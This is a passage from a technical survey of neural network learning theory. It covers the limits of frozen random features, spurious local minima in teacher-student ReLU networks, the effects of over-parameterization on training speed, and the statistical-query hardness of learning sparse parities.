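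where $f^*_{>\ell}$ is what remains of the target after subtracting its best approximation by a polynomial of degree $\ell$. The network does as well as that polynomial and no better. As the network widens, the error falls near $m=d$, $d^2$ and $d^3$ and stays flat in between, like a staircase.

Counting explains why the network can't do better. In $d$ dimensions there are

$$B(d,\ell)=\binom{d+\ell-1}{\ell}-\binom{d+\ell-3}{\ell-2}$$

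uncorrelated polynomials of degree exactly $\ell$. The first term counts the products of $\ell$ inputs, repeats allowed, and the second (zero for $\ell=1$) removes those that the fixed input length makes redundant. Random neurons favor no direction, so all of these have the same eigenvalue and therefore, in the terms of the previous section, the same learnability. The learnabilities add up to at most $m$, so each is at most $m/B(d,\ell)$. With 100 inputs the numbers are:

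| Degree | Uncorrelated polynomials of that degree | Running total, with the constant | Most that 1,000 frozen neurons can fit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 100% |
| 2 | 5,049 | 5,150 | 20% |
| 3 | 171,600 | 176,750 | 0.6% |

A linear target thus takes about 100 neurons, a quadratic one at least 5,000 and a cubic one at least 170,000. These are minimums, and the thresholds in the theorem are 100, 10,000 and a million. Extra width does let the network learn richer targets here, as the richer-function explanation predicts, but the width required rises steeply with the target's degree.

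Ghorbani and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide frozen network follows the same staircase, with the number of samples $n$ in place of the number of neurons $m$. The lower bound applies to any kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs, which includes the kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network of any depth. The target $x_1^3-3x_1$ depends on a single input, yet in the kernel regime no such network beats a constant guess until $n$ approaches $d^3$. Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that when width and data are both finite, the smaller of the two determines the degree of polynomial the network can learn. The formula in the previous section is consistent with this conjecture, since its learnabilities add up to at most the smaller number.

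Training the hidden weights without leaving the kernel regime raises the degree of polynomial the network can learn by one, because $m$ neurons then have $md$ trainable parameters instead of $m$, but there is no gain per parameter. With $d = 100$, a thousand neurons have 100,000 parameters, which is plenty for a quadratic target but too few for a general cubic.

What fixed neurons can fit also depends on their activation function. A plain ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even one, since $\max\{u,0\}=u/2+|u|/2$, so without bias terms no number of frozen ReLU neurons can fit a cubic term. Similarly, a lemma in Bai and Lee's *Beyond Linearization* (2019) constructs $\langle\beta,x\rangle^p$ from random ReLU neurons only when $p$ is 1 or even. Its bound on the mean squared output weight grows as $d^p$ for inputs of length $\sqrt d$.

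Ghorbani and colleagues avoided the problem in their simulations by using $\max\{u-0.5,0\}$. With 20 to 100 inputs, frozen networks did no better than a constant guess on a quadratic target, the sum of squares of half the inputs minus the sum of squares of the other half. The tangent kernel model learned the quadratic but failed on a sum of cubic terms. When they drew the hidden weights along the coordinate axes instead of in random directions, and again trained only the output layer, the error on the cubic target fell well below that of a constant guess. Frozen neurons could therefore do better on this target with better directions, but training only the output layer cannot change their directions.

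### How well the staircase fits one neuron

A single ReLU neuron, $\max\{\langle w^*,x\rangle,0\}$ with $w^*$ of length 1, is the simplest target with a direction to find. In high dimension, $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ is approximately standard Gaussian, so we can calculate how much of the neuron each polynomial degree accounts for.

| Width of the frozen network | Share of the target's variance left unexplained |
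|---|---|
| between $d$ and $d^2$ | 27% |
| between $d^2$ and $d^4$ | 3.3% |
| between $d^4$ and $d^6$ | 1.4% |

The neuron has no cubic part, so fitting degree-3 terms doesn't reduce the error. With 100 inputs, the error stays near 3.3% as the network grows from about ten thousand neurons to millions. Reducing it tenfold requires fitting terms of degree 12, and there are about four quadrillion uncorrelated polynomials of that degree. A frozen network can therefore roughly approximate a single neuron with fairly few neurons, but an accurate approximation would take impractically many.

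### A lower bound that is exponential in the dimension

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, turned that difficulty into an exponential lower bound. Their inputs are standard Gaussian, and their features can be any functions of a random linear transformation of the input, including untrained networks of any depth. They prove that there is an offset $b^*$, of size at most $6d^4+1$, such that for every $w^*$ of length $d^3$ a mean squared error of at most $\tfrac1{50}$ requires

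$$m\cdot\max_i|u_i|\;\ge\;\frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4},$$

with high probability over the draw of the features. Here $u_i$ are the output weights and $c$ is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the size of the output weights has to be exponential in $d$.

A linear target already shows part of the problem. Suppose the target is $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ and the features are $m$ random linear functions. Every combination of them lies in a random $m$-dimensional subspace, which on average contains only a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of $w^*$. Yehudai and Shamir prove that with $m\le d/2$ the squared error is almost surely at least a quarter of the target's variance. The cost here is only proportional to $d$, and the ReLU proof raises it by replacing the line with a wave:

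$$\psi(z)=[z+a]_++2\sum_{n=1}^{a}(-1)^n[z+a-2n]_+-1,\qquad a=6d^2+1,$$

where $[z]_+=\max\{z,0\}$. This function zigzags between $-1$ and $1$ and repeats every 4 units. Point the wave in a direction by taking $\psi(\langle w,x\rangle)$ with $w$ of length $d$. With 100 inputs, $\langle w,x\rangle$ has a standard deviation of 100, so the wave runs through 25 cycles within one standard deviation.

Two such waves in different directions drift in and out of step many times, so they are almost uncorrelated. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a single function can resemble only a few of the corresponding waves. In exact terms, if $f$ is any fixed function and $w$ is random, the squared correlation between $f$ and the wave is on average at most $20\,\mathbb E[f^2]\,e^{-cd}$. (The residual-network separation uses a similar count,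 with products of secret inputs in place of waves.)

A weighted sum of $m$ features then has a correlation with a typical wave of at most $m\max_i|u_i|$ times an exponentially small number. Since the wave has a mean square of at least $\tfrac16$, expanding the squared error gives

$$\mathbb E\Big(\sum_i u_if_i-\psi\Big)^2\;\ge\;\frac16-2\,m\max_i|u_i|\,e^{-c'd}.$$

So fixed features of reasonable number and size cannot fit the wave. The wave is a sum of about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons, or 60,000 for $d=100$, which share one direction and differ only in their offsets. If the features could fit every one of these neurons accurately, the sum of those fits would also fit the wave, so the features must fail to fit at least one neuron accurately.

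The neuron's direction does not matter, because rotating Gaussian inputs and random features leaves their distribution unchanged. The errors of the 60,000 fits add up, so each fit has to be very precise. Yehudai and Shamir multiply the neuron by $d^2$ to state the required precision as a fixed error of $\tfrac1{50}$, which is why the weights in the theorem are so large.

That rescaling affects how to read the result. With $d=100$ the weight vector has length one million, so the neuron's output varies by about a million, while a squared error of $\tfrac1{50}$ means being off by about 0.14. For a small offset, this squared error is less than $10^{-13}$ of the output's variance. Yehudai and Shamir note that with shorter weights, the exponential bound applies only at a smaller error. The claim that random features cannot fit a single ReLU neuron therefore holds only at a precision that gets stricter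 as the dimension grows. At a fixed relative precision, the staircase implies a large power of $d$ instead of an exponential.

Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the output weights was unnecessary. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved this in *Approximate is Good Enough*, so the number of features alone must be exponential. Suppose a class contains $t$ nearly uncorrelated functions, each with a mean square of 1 and no pair with a correlation above $1/(2t)$. Then fitting every function in the class to an average loss of $\varepsilon$, where the loss is half the squared error, takes at least $(1-4\varepsilon)\,t$ features, even if the features are random.

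### Training the neuron instead

A single neuron of the same form as the target can learn it when gradient descent trains its weights. Citing earlier work by Mei and co-workers, Ghorbani and colleagues report that learning begins at about $d\log d$ samples and that the error then falls as $(d\log d)/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. With 100 inputs and ignoring constants, about 46,000 samples bring the error to 0.01. Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many samples, whereas a frozen network has to fit polynomials of much higher degree. A single trained neuron therefore learns this target better than a frozen network of any practical width.

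The comparison is inexact because the positive results impose technical conditions on the neuron function and usually leave out the offset, while the exponential lower bound depends on choosing one. Yehudai and Shamir say they do not believe the offset is a real obstacle to the analysis. Ghorbani and colleagues' comparison avoids this mismatch because their lower bound covers neurons without offsets, but that bound rules out only widths and sample sizes that are polynomial in $d$.

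### Which guarantees the objection reaches

Yehudai and Shamir were criticizing a style of proof rather than neural networks. A proof that relies on the hidden neurons barely changing can guarantee success only on targets that fixed features already fit. One of their examples is the 2018 paper by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, whose two-layer theorem fits the description because its proof holds the on/off patterns at their starting values. The later bounds that need far fewer neurons also compare the network with a model that is linear around its starting weights, so the objection applies to them too, though it does not make any of these theorems wrong.

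Such guarantees can require extremely wide networks, as Yehudai and Shamir's own positive result shows. They prove that SGD on a wide two-layer network does nearly as well as any polynomial of degree $k$ with bounded coefficients, for any distribution of inputs of length at most 1. For quadratic targets with 100 inputs, their theorem requires more than $10^{147}$ neurons, while Ghorbani and colleagues' staircase theorem requires about 10,000. The staircase theorem can require so many fewer partly because it assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

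The objection is harder to apply to the three-layer theorem, because its proof lets the features change. But nested kernels can learn roughly the same targets, and a second version of Yehudai and Shamir's bound covers kernels and any other features drawn in advance, though the hard direction $w^*$ may then depend on how the features are drawn. Kernels therefore cannot match every single-neuron target at high precision. The objection does not apply to the residual-network result, which proves that a trained network succeeds where kernels fail. Kamath and colleagues note that their counting method recovers that result's lower bound on kernels.

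All of these lower bounds concern squared error. Classification only requires the output to have the right sign, and Kamath and colleagues explain that a comparable result is much harder to prove there, because a super-polynomial bound for an explicit class of targets would also settle a long-standing question about how large certain simple circuits must be. They do prove a smaller gap for the case where the label equals one of $d$ inputs, each $\pm1$. A learner that checks the inputs one by one needs about $\log d$ samples, while any kernel or fixed set of features needs a number proportional to $d$.

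### Near-optimal rates for polynomials

Other researchers take polynomials as the targets and study how few samples a network needs. A general polynomial of degree $k$ in $d$ inputs has about $d^k$ free coefficients, so with $n$ noisy samples no method can guarantee a risk below the order of $d^k/n$. Reaching a small risk $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least about $d^k/\varepsilon$ samples, while Nichani and co-workers (2022) needed about $d^k/\varepsilon^2$. For quadratic targets with 100 inputs and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the lower limit is one million samples and their result requires a hundred million, ignoring constants.

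*Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning* (Yang, 2025) reaches the lower limit with a network in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of polynomials of its input, one for each degree. A single gradient step on both layers identifies the highest degree the target contains, and the network drops all higher degrees. Gradient descent then trains only the output layer. Overestimating the degree by one would multiply the number of samples needed by about $d$. The feature learning here consists only of finding the degree, because the neurons' directions stay random.

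*Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (Yang and Li, 2026) comes within a logarithmic factor of the same rate with ReLU neurons. The method adds each neuron's starting on/off pattern as an extra feature, because the plain ReLU network's kernel misses odd degrees from 3 upward. At every step it also projects the training errors onto the leading directions of the kernel, as many as there are linearly independent polynomials up to degree $k$, to avoid fitting noise in the higher degrees.

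Their theorem requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^{2k}$ and the width to be at least of order $(n/d^k)^{25/2}d^{5/2}$. For quadratic targets with 100 inputs, that means a hundred million samples and $10^{55}$ neurons. Yang and Li say the projection takes the method beyond the usual kernel limit. However, their proof keeps every neuron close to its starting weights, so the result mostly refines the theory of fixed features.

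Fixed features are therefore close to optimal for a general polynomial, and training the hidden neurons could help little. A large improvement requires a target with some structure, such as dependence on only a few directions.

### Letting the neurons move

*Beyond Linearization* was an early attempt to exploit such structure. It replaces the linear approximation of the network with the quadratic term, which captures the second-order effect of changing the hidden weights. According to Yang and Li, this model efficiently learns sparse polynomials and polynomials that depend on a single direction of the input. Nichani and colleagues combined the linear and quadratic terms to learn a general low-degree polynomial plus a sparse term of higher degree.

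Damian and co-workers (2022) assumed that the target depends on only $r$ directions and trained the network in two stages. For a polynomial of degree $k$, Yang and Li quote an error bound of order $\sqrt{dr^k/n}+\sqrt{r^k/m}$. With 100 inputs, three directions and degree 4, $dr^k$ is 8,100, while $d^k$ is 100 million. The saving in width is even larger, because the width term depends on $r^k=81$ and not on $d$.

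*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) tests this on a target that depends on one direction out of 300, through the function $2t^2+3t+4\sin 2t$. The leading component of a fixed ReLU kernel had almost no overlap with the quadratic feature along that direction. A second kernel, given the direction in advance, fit the target well. As the training set grew, the error of an ordinary ReLU network with 400 trained neurons approached that of the second kernel, although the network had to learn the direction from the data.

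Training every neuron may be unnecessary. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which a proportion $P$ of the neurons are trainable and the rest stay frozen. In one setting, with five inputs and starting weights at ten times the best scale, the paper's error bound counts a frozen neuron as about $\tfrac1{68}$ of a well-placed one. A thousand frozen neurons then count as about 15 well-placed ones, and making 41 of them trainable raises the total to about 55. The paper reports that a trainable proportion of about 4.1% captures 90% of the improvement in the error bound.

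The bound for the fully frozen network is about 1,600 times the bound for the fully trainable one. With 4.1% of the neurons trainable, it is still about 160 times as large as the fully trainable bound. The bound also assumes, without proof, that gradient descent moves the trainable neurons to good positions. In the experiments, which include networks of up to 15 layers, the training loss usually fell quickly as the first few neurons became trainable and more slowly after that.

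## Student networks with more neurons than the teacher

A student network with $m$ neurons can exactly represent a teacher with $k \le m$ neurons of the same kind, so its approximation error is zero. Neurons beyond $k$ can't reduce this error further, but they can still change which function training finds.

In an early experiment, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014, *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*) drew random 150-dimensional inputs, labeled them with a random two-layer network of 60 ReLU neurons, and used SGD to train students with 60, 120, 240 and 480 neurons. The wider students converged much faster.

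Livni and colleagues could explain only the extreme case where the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training samples, not why 120 neurons should do better than 60. In the extreme case, random hidden weights almost always give the samples linearly independent features. Some choice of output weights then fits every label exactly, and finding it is a convex problem. They expected such a large network to overfit, but took the argument as a hint that computation gets easier as surplus neurons are added.

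### Bad minima when student and teacher are the same size

One possible reason is that training gets stuck. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, and it is spurious if its loss is higher than the lowest possible loss. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for such points in the loss

$$F(w_1,\dots,w_m)=\frac12\,\mathbb E_x\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{\langle w_i,x\rangle,0\}-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max\{\langle v_j,x\rangle,0\}\Big)^2 .$$

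The inputs are standard Gaussian, and taking the expectation over them is equivalent to having unlimited data, so there is no overfitting. The teacher's weight vectors $v_j$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. All output weights equal 1.

Gradient descent never lands exactly on a minimum, so Safran and Shamir needed a proof that one lies nearby. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a point with a loss well above zero. Suppose the slope there is at most $\epsilon$, the smallest curvature is $\lambda$, and the third derivative in any direction is at most $B$. Moving a distance $t$ in any direction then changes the loss by at least

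$$-\epsilon t+\frac{\lambda t^2}{2}-\frac{Bt^3}{6}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough, this is positive at some small distance $r$. The loss is higher everywhere on a sphere of radius $r$ than at its center, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. A computer checked the bounds using arithmetic with guaranteed accuracy, so rounding errors can't invalidate them.

In this way they proved that spurious minima exist for every teacher size from 6 to 20 when $m=k$. The result also holds for any larger number of inputs. When there are many inputs, it covers nearly all randomly drawn teachers of these sizes, because random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular.

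In the six-neuron case, five student neurons nearly match five teacher neurons, each with a component of 0.99 along its match. The sixth points the wrong way, with a component of $-0.60$ along the remaining teacher neuron. The other five partly compensate, each with a component of 0.31 along that teacher neuron.

To see how often training ends at such points, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum.

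| Teacher neurons $k$ | Student with $k$ neurons | Student with $k+1$ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | not run |

With two or more extra neurons, they found no spurious minima, but they could test only teachers of up to 18 neurons because student networks were limited to 20. One extra neuron helps less as the teacher grows, so two may also stop being enough for larger teachers.

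The runs that got stuck still fit the teacher closely. For $k=20$, the average loss at the spurious minima was 0.033, compared with 3.4 for always predicting the teacher's mean output, so the stuck students accounted for about 99% of the variance in the labels. The extra neuron therefore matters much more for recovering the teacher exactly than for fitting it roughly.

### Splitting a neuron in two

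Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proposed a mechanism that splits one neuron $w$ at a spurious minimum into two neurons, $\alpha w$ and $(1-\alpha)w$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The two neurons activate for the same inputs and their outputs add up to the original neuron's output, so the function and the loss stay the same. But the wider network can now move the two neurons separately.

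The calculation is short. Before the split, moving the neuron in a direction $u$ of length 1 changes the loss with curvature $\tfrac12+h(u)$. The $\tfrac12$ comes from the change in the neuron's output. The term $h(u)$ comes from the network's remaining error and can be negative, but at a minimum the total cannot be. After the split, move one piece along $u$ and the other by the same amount the opposite way. Their changes in output cancel to first order, the $\tfrac12$ disappears, and the curvature becomes

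$$\frac{h(u)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} .$$

If $h(u)=-0.3$, the whole neuron is at a minimum with curvature 0.2. Splitting the neuron in half turns this minimum into a saddle point, because the loss has curvature $-1.2$ in the direction that moves the two halves apart, so they can lower the loss by separating.

The argument works only if some neuron has a negative $h(u)$ in some direction. Safran and colleagues prove that one does when $m\le k$ and the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most $k$. In the six-neuron example the lengths add up to 5.98. They could not prove that the lengths stay within this limit at every minimum (their general bound is $km$, or 36 in the example), so they tested it. For each $k$ from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from ordinary random starts and 100 times from very large starting weights. Every minimum they found met the condition.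 At each of these minima, every neuron also had a direction with negative $h$, so splitting any of them would have created a direction in which the loss decreases.

This is good evidence about the old minima, but a wider network may have new spurious minima that are not split copies of old ones. A descent direction at one point also does not prove that gradient descent reaches zero loss.

### Which minima survive one extra neuron

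The wider network has new minima. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, sorted spurious minima into families by their symmetry, for teachers with as many neurons as inputs. Adding one neuron to the student eliminates the family in which all its neurons play the same role. In another family, one neuron plays a different role from the rest, as in the six-neuron example. This family exists for six or more inputs when $m=k$ and for eight or more with one extra neuron, but it doesn't exist with two extra neurons. Safran and Shamir's runs also first got stuck at six inputs when $m=k$ and at eight with one extra neuron.

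In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) classify the minima by the number of student neurons that are reversed, meaning they point away from a teacher neuron. They track only the inner products between pairs of weight vectors rather than all the weights, because these products determine the loss exactly for any number of inputs. The loss values at which training stops fall into separate levels, roughly one for each number of reversed neurons. A reversed neuron stays reversed because the other neurons change direction and size to compensate for it, which leaves no slope in the loss to turn it around.

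They followed gradient descent from 10,000 random starts with a 17-neuron teacher:

| Reversed neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The rows cover about 96% of the runs with 17 neurons and 81% of those with 18. Adding one neuron eliminates the minima with a single reversed neuron, which is consistent with the splitting argument. Minima with two or more reversed neurons still occur, but Huang and colleagues stress that these are new arrangements rather than old minima with a neuron added. The smallest spurious minimum that Safran and Shamir found with a surplus neuron is consistent with this. It has eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons, and two of the student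 neurons point away from the same teacher neuron.

The percentages depend on the set-up. With 17 teacher neurons and 18 student neurons, about 21% of Safran and Shamir's runs got stuck, roughly half the 41% that failed to reach zero loss here. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, plain gradient descent with 19 neurons had a success rate of only 77.5%, against 99.5% when the output weights were trained as well. In all the comparisons, the first extra neuron raises the success rate several-fold.

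Huang and colleagues also tried constraining the weights. If every student neuron's weight vector must keep the same length and stay perpendicular to the others, these minima cannot exist, because the aligned neurons can no longer change length to compensate. But training under this constraint was so slow that it had not converged after 12 million steps.

### A minimum that no width removes

All of these teachers have perpendicular neurons of equal strength. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) study a teacher whose neurons are not all perpendicular. It has two inputs and three neurons of equal strength, pointing at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. They prove that every student with three or more neurons has a spurious minimum in which all output weights are positive, and they checked their proofs in the proof assistant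 Lean.

The construction instead uses splitting to preserve a minimum. At the three-neuron student's spurious minimum, one neuron has a positive $h$ in the only direction in which it can turn, so splitting it and moving the pieces apart raises the loss. A student with a thousand neurons can therefore point 998 of them in that neuron's original direction, with a combined strength equal to that of the original neuron, and still be at a local minimum. This does not contradict the 2020 theorem, which requires perpendicular teacher neurons, because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a minimum has at least one neuron whose splitting lets the loss decrease, and the surplus neurons may be elsewhere.

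The result shows that spurious minima can remain however wide the network is, at least for networks of this form. It does not show how often training ends in one. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that their theorems describe the loss and do not predict what a particular algorithm will do.

Two of their other results describe what surplus neurons can do at such a point. With three or more inputs, a local minimum that leaves any neuron with zero output weight must have zero loss, so a spurious minimum has no idle neurons. With two inputs, a point of zero slope with positive output weights has at most twice as many distinct neuron directions as the teacher has neurons. The thousand-neuron student above therefore has at most six distinct directions at such a point, and the rest of its neurons are duplicates.

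Zimmermann and colleagues succeed where extra width fails by adding a skip connection, a trained linear term $\langle b,x\rangle$ that runs directly from the input to the output. A ReLU is the sum of a linear half and an absolute-value half, which is also why frozen ReLU neurons without offsets cannot fit cubic terms. Without the skip connection, the student's neurons have to match both parts of the teacher at once. With it, $b$ corrects any error in the linear part, so the neurons have to match only the absolute values. Since $|z| = |-z|$, a neuron that points in exactly the opposite direction to the teacher's then works as well as one that points in the same direction.

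Zimmermann and colleagues prove that if the teacher's output weights are positive and its neurons' directions all lie in one plane, then every local minimum where the student's output weights are non-negative has zero loss. The result holds for any number of inputs, and the student needs only as many neurons as the teacher. However, the restriction to a plane excludes the perpendicular teachers with six or more neurons that Safran and Shamir studied. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction is unnecessary, but their argument relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious counterpart in higher dimensions.

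### A hundred training samples

Extra neurons could also cause overfitting when the training set is finite. Akiyama and Suzuki (2021), in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained students of 5, 10 and 100 neurons on 100 noiseless samples from a five-neuron teacher with five inputs. The 100-neuron student's training and test losses were both low and almost equal. The 5- and 10-neuron students overfit, and the 5-neuron student also did not reach the best solution.

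Counting parameters would suggest the opposite. The five-neuron student has 30 weights for 100 samples and the hundred-neuron student has 600, so the widest student is overparameterized relative to both the teacher and the data. The difference comes from the penalty that Akiyama and Suzuki add to the training loss,

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}|a_j|\,\|w_j\| ,$$

where $a_j$ is the output weight of neuron $j$. It charges for the total strength of the neurons and pushes the strength of unhelpful ones to zero. They prove that, with perpendicular teacher neurons, positive teacher output weights, enough samples and a small $\lambda$, the best solution has exactly as many active directions as the teacher, each close to the right one. This holds however wide the student is. Ordinary weight decay on both layers has the same effect, and in a further run with ten neurons it gave almost the same loss curves.

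In a smaller experiment with two inputs, a two-neuron teacher and 15 student neurons, the student neurons that started near a teacher direction moved toward it, and those that started far away faded out. A wider student is more likely to start with a neuron near each teacher direction, although its final network is still narrow.

This is one small experiment. It also used step sizes that depend on the length of each neuron's weights, so it does not show that plain SGD without a penalty would do as well. The theorem that gradient descent finds the best solution requires a width that grows at least as fast as $e^{1/\alpha^2}$, where $\alpha$ is a step-size constant that must be below $\lambda^2/(8C^2)$ and $C$ bounds the training loss. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $C=1$, that is more than $10^{277{,}000}$ neurons, ignoring constants, although 100 were enough in the experiment.

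### Surplus neurons slow the last stage of training

Extra neurons can also slow training, most clearly when the teacher has a single neuron. A one-neuron student has no spurious minima in this case, so extra neurons aren't needed to remove them. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, compare students of different widths on this task, with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. The one-neuron student's loss falls exponentially with the number of steps $T$. For any student with two or more neurons, they prove that the loss converges to zero, but only at a rate of $1/T^3$. They also prove a matching lower bound for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so a better analysis could not remove the slowdown.

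Their simplest example has two student neurons that mirror each other on either side of the teacher's weight vector $v$:

$$w_1=\lambda_1v+\lambda_2v^{\perp},\qquad w_2=\lambda_1v-\lambda_2v^{\perp},$$

where $v^\perp$ is perpendicular to $v$ and has the same length. The sum of the two neurons is $2\lambda_1v$, and $\lambda_1$ approaches its correct value of $\tfrac12$ exponentially fast. What remains is the sideways part $\lambda_2$. Once the sum is right, the student makes errors only on inputs for which one of its neurons is on and the other is off. These inputs form a thin wedge. Its share of all inputs is proportional to $\lambda_2$ and the squared error within it to $\lambda_2^2$, so the loss is proportional to $\lambda_2^3$. As the wedge closes, there are fewer and smaller errors left to learn from. With step size $\eta$, each step changes the sideways part by about

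$$\lambda_2\;\to\;\lambda_2\Big(1-\frac{2\eta}{\pi}\lambda_2\Big),$$

which gives $\lambda_2\approx\pi/(2\eta T)$ and, for a teacher of length 1, a loss of about $1.6/(\eta T)^3$.

With Xu and Du's step size of 0.05, the pair takes about 2,400 steps to bring the loss to one millionth and about 24,000 to bring it to one billionth. The single neuron takes roughly 140 steps to go from one millionth to one billionth.

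The loss still falls exponentially if all student neurons start identical or all start parallel to the teacher, because then the neurons have no differences perpendicular to the teacher that must disappear. Random initialization produces either case with probability zero.

The splitting calculation shows why surplus neurons help gradient descent escape spurious minima but also flatten the loss around a perfect fit. When two neurons share one teacher direction, the loss has curvature $h(u)/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$ as they move apart. At many spurious minima, $h(u)$ is negative for some direction, so the pair can escape. At a perfect fit the error is zero, so $h(u)$ is zero and the loss is almost flat as the pair moves apart. Safran and colleagues prove a related result for perpendicular teachers of any size. With $m=k$, the loss curves upward in every direction around each perfect fit, so gradient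 descent that starts close enough converges quickly. With even one extra neuron, the loss is not convex near a typical perfect fit.

Xu and Du's proof requires starting weights of order $m^{-4226}$ relative to the teacher's, or about $10^{-1272}$ for a two-neuron student. The slowdown does not depend on such small weights, because it also appeared in their simulations with ordinary starting weights at every width above one that they tried. Richert and co-workers had earlier seen a similar effect in simulations with S-shaped neurons, where the loss fell as $1/T^2$.

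The slowdown matters only if the goal is a very small loss. With noisy labels or limited data, other errors usually dominate long before the loss reaches one millionth. For larger teachers, a student that trains more slowly can also be the better choice. In Huang and colleagues' runs, 87% of the 17-neuron students stopped at a positive loss that more training steps would not have reduced.

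## Finding a few relevant bits: width and the sparse parity problem

The student networks that stopped at a spurious minimum had still learned most of what their teacher did, but for some targets gradient descent has almost no signal to follow at the start of training. The standard example is sparse parity, which a network of three neurons can express but may need an enormous dataset to learn. Adding neurons can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

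### Three neurons are enough to express a parity

Each input is a list of $D$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The label is the product of $k$ of the bits,

$$y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i ,$$

and the learner has to work out which $k$ bits are in the set $S$. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare the task to a light bulb with $D$ switches, of which only $k$ are connected. Flipping a connected switch always changes the bulb, whatever the positions of the others. With 1,000 bits and $k=3$ there are 166,167,000 possible sets.

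If $S$ is known, the problem is easy. The label depends only on the sum $t$ of the relevant bits, which for $k=3$ is $-3$, $-1$, $1$ or $3$, with labels $-1$, $1$, $-1$ and $1$. Three ReLU neurons and a constant reproduce this zigzag:

$$f=-1+[t+3]_+-2[t+1]_++2[t-1]_+ .$$

The other 997 bits get a weight of zero, so the network needs no more neurons for a million bits than for ten.

About 35 samples are almost always enough to identify $S$, because a wrong set predicts each label correctly only half the time. The difficulty is in computing $S$ from the samples. If the labels have no noise, they form a system of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly. This method fails with even a little noise, and computer scientists widely believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows as a power of $D$, with an exponent proportional to $k$.

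### Why gradients carry little information

Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 4, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying the guessed parity by the label gives $x_3x_4$, which averages to zero. A guess with two correct bits therefore has zero correlation with the label, just like a guess with none, so the learner can't tell from this correlation that it is close.

Gradient descent has the same problem. For any one weight, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is the average of $y\cdot q(x)$, where $q$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. This average measures how strongly the label correlates with $q$, a function determined by the network's current weights. When $q$ is scaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$, theorists call such a measurement a statistical query.

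As in the lower bounds for kernel methods, the possible parities are all uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of their correlations with $q$ add up to at most 1. Since there are 166 million parities, a typical correlation is at most 0.00008. But a gradient estimated from $N$ samples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.01 for 10,000 samples. At most 10,000 of the parities can have a correlation with $q$ stronger than 0.01. For all the others, this entry of the gradient is indistinguishable from noise.

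A network with $P$ parameters makes $P$ such measurements at every step, and $PT$ in $T$ steps. Edelman and colleagues prove that training fails on at least one parity unless

$$\frac{P\,T}{\tau^2\,\delta}>\frac12\binom Dk ,$$

where $\tau$ is the error in each entry of the gradient and $\delta$ is the probability of success. Since $1/\tau^2$ is roughly the number of samples, the left side multiplies network size, training steps, data and luck. Luck counts because someone with a method that works one time in a thousand can run it a thousand times. For 1,000 bits and $k=3$ the right side is 83 million, and a shortage of one resource can be made good with more of another.

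The bound assumes worst-case errors of size $\tau$, whereas real sampling errors are random. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that it therefore does not directly apply to ordinary gradient descent. It also cannot explain why one particular parity is hard to learn, because a learner could have that parity built in. SGD can also learn any parity on a network contrived to carry out Gaussian elimination. The bound is a guide to what ordinary networks can do, and experiments have to show how closely they follow it.

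### How a single neuron finds the bits

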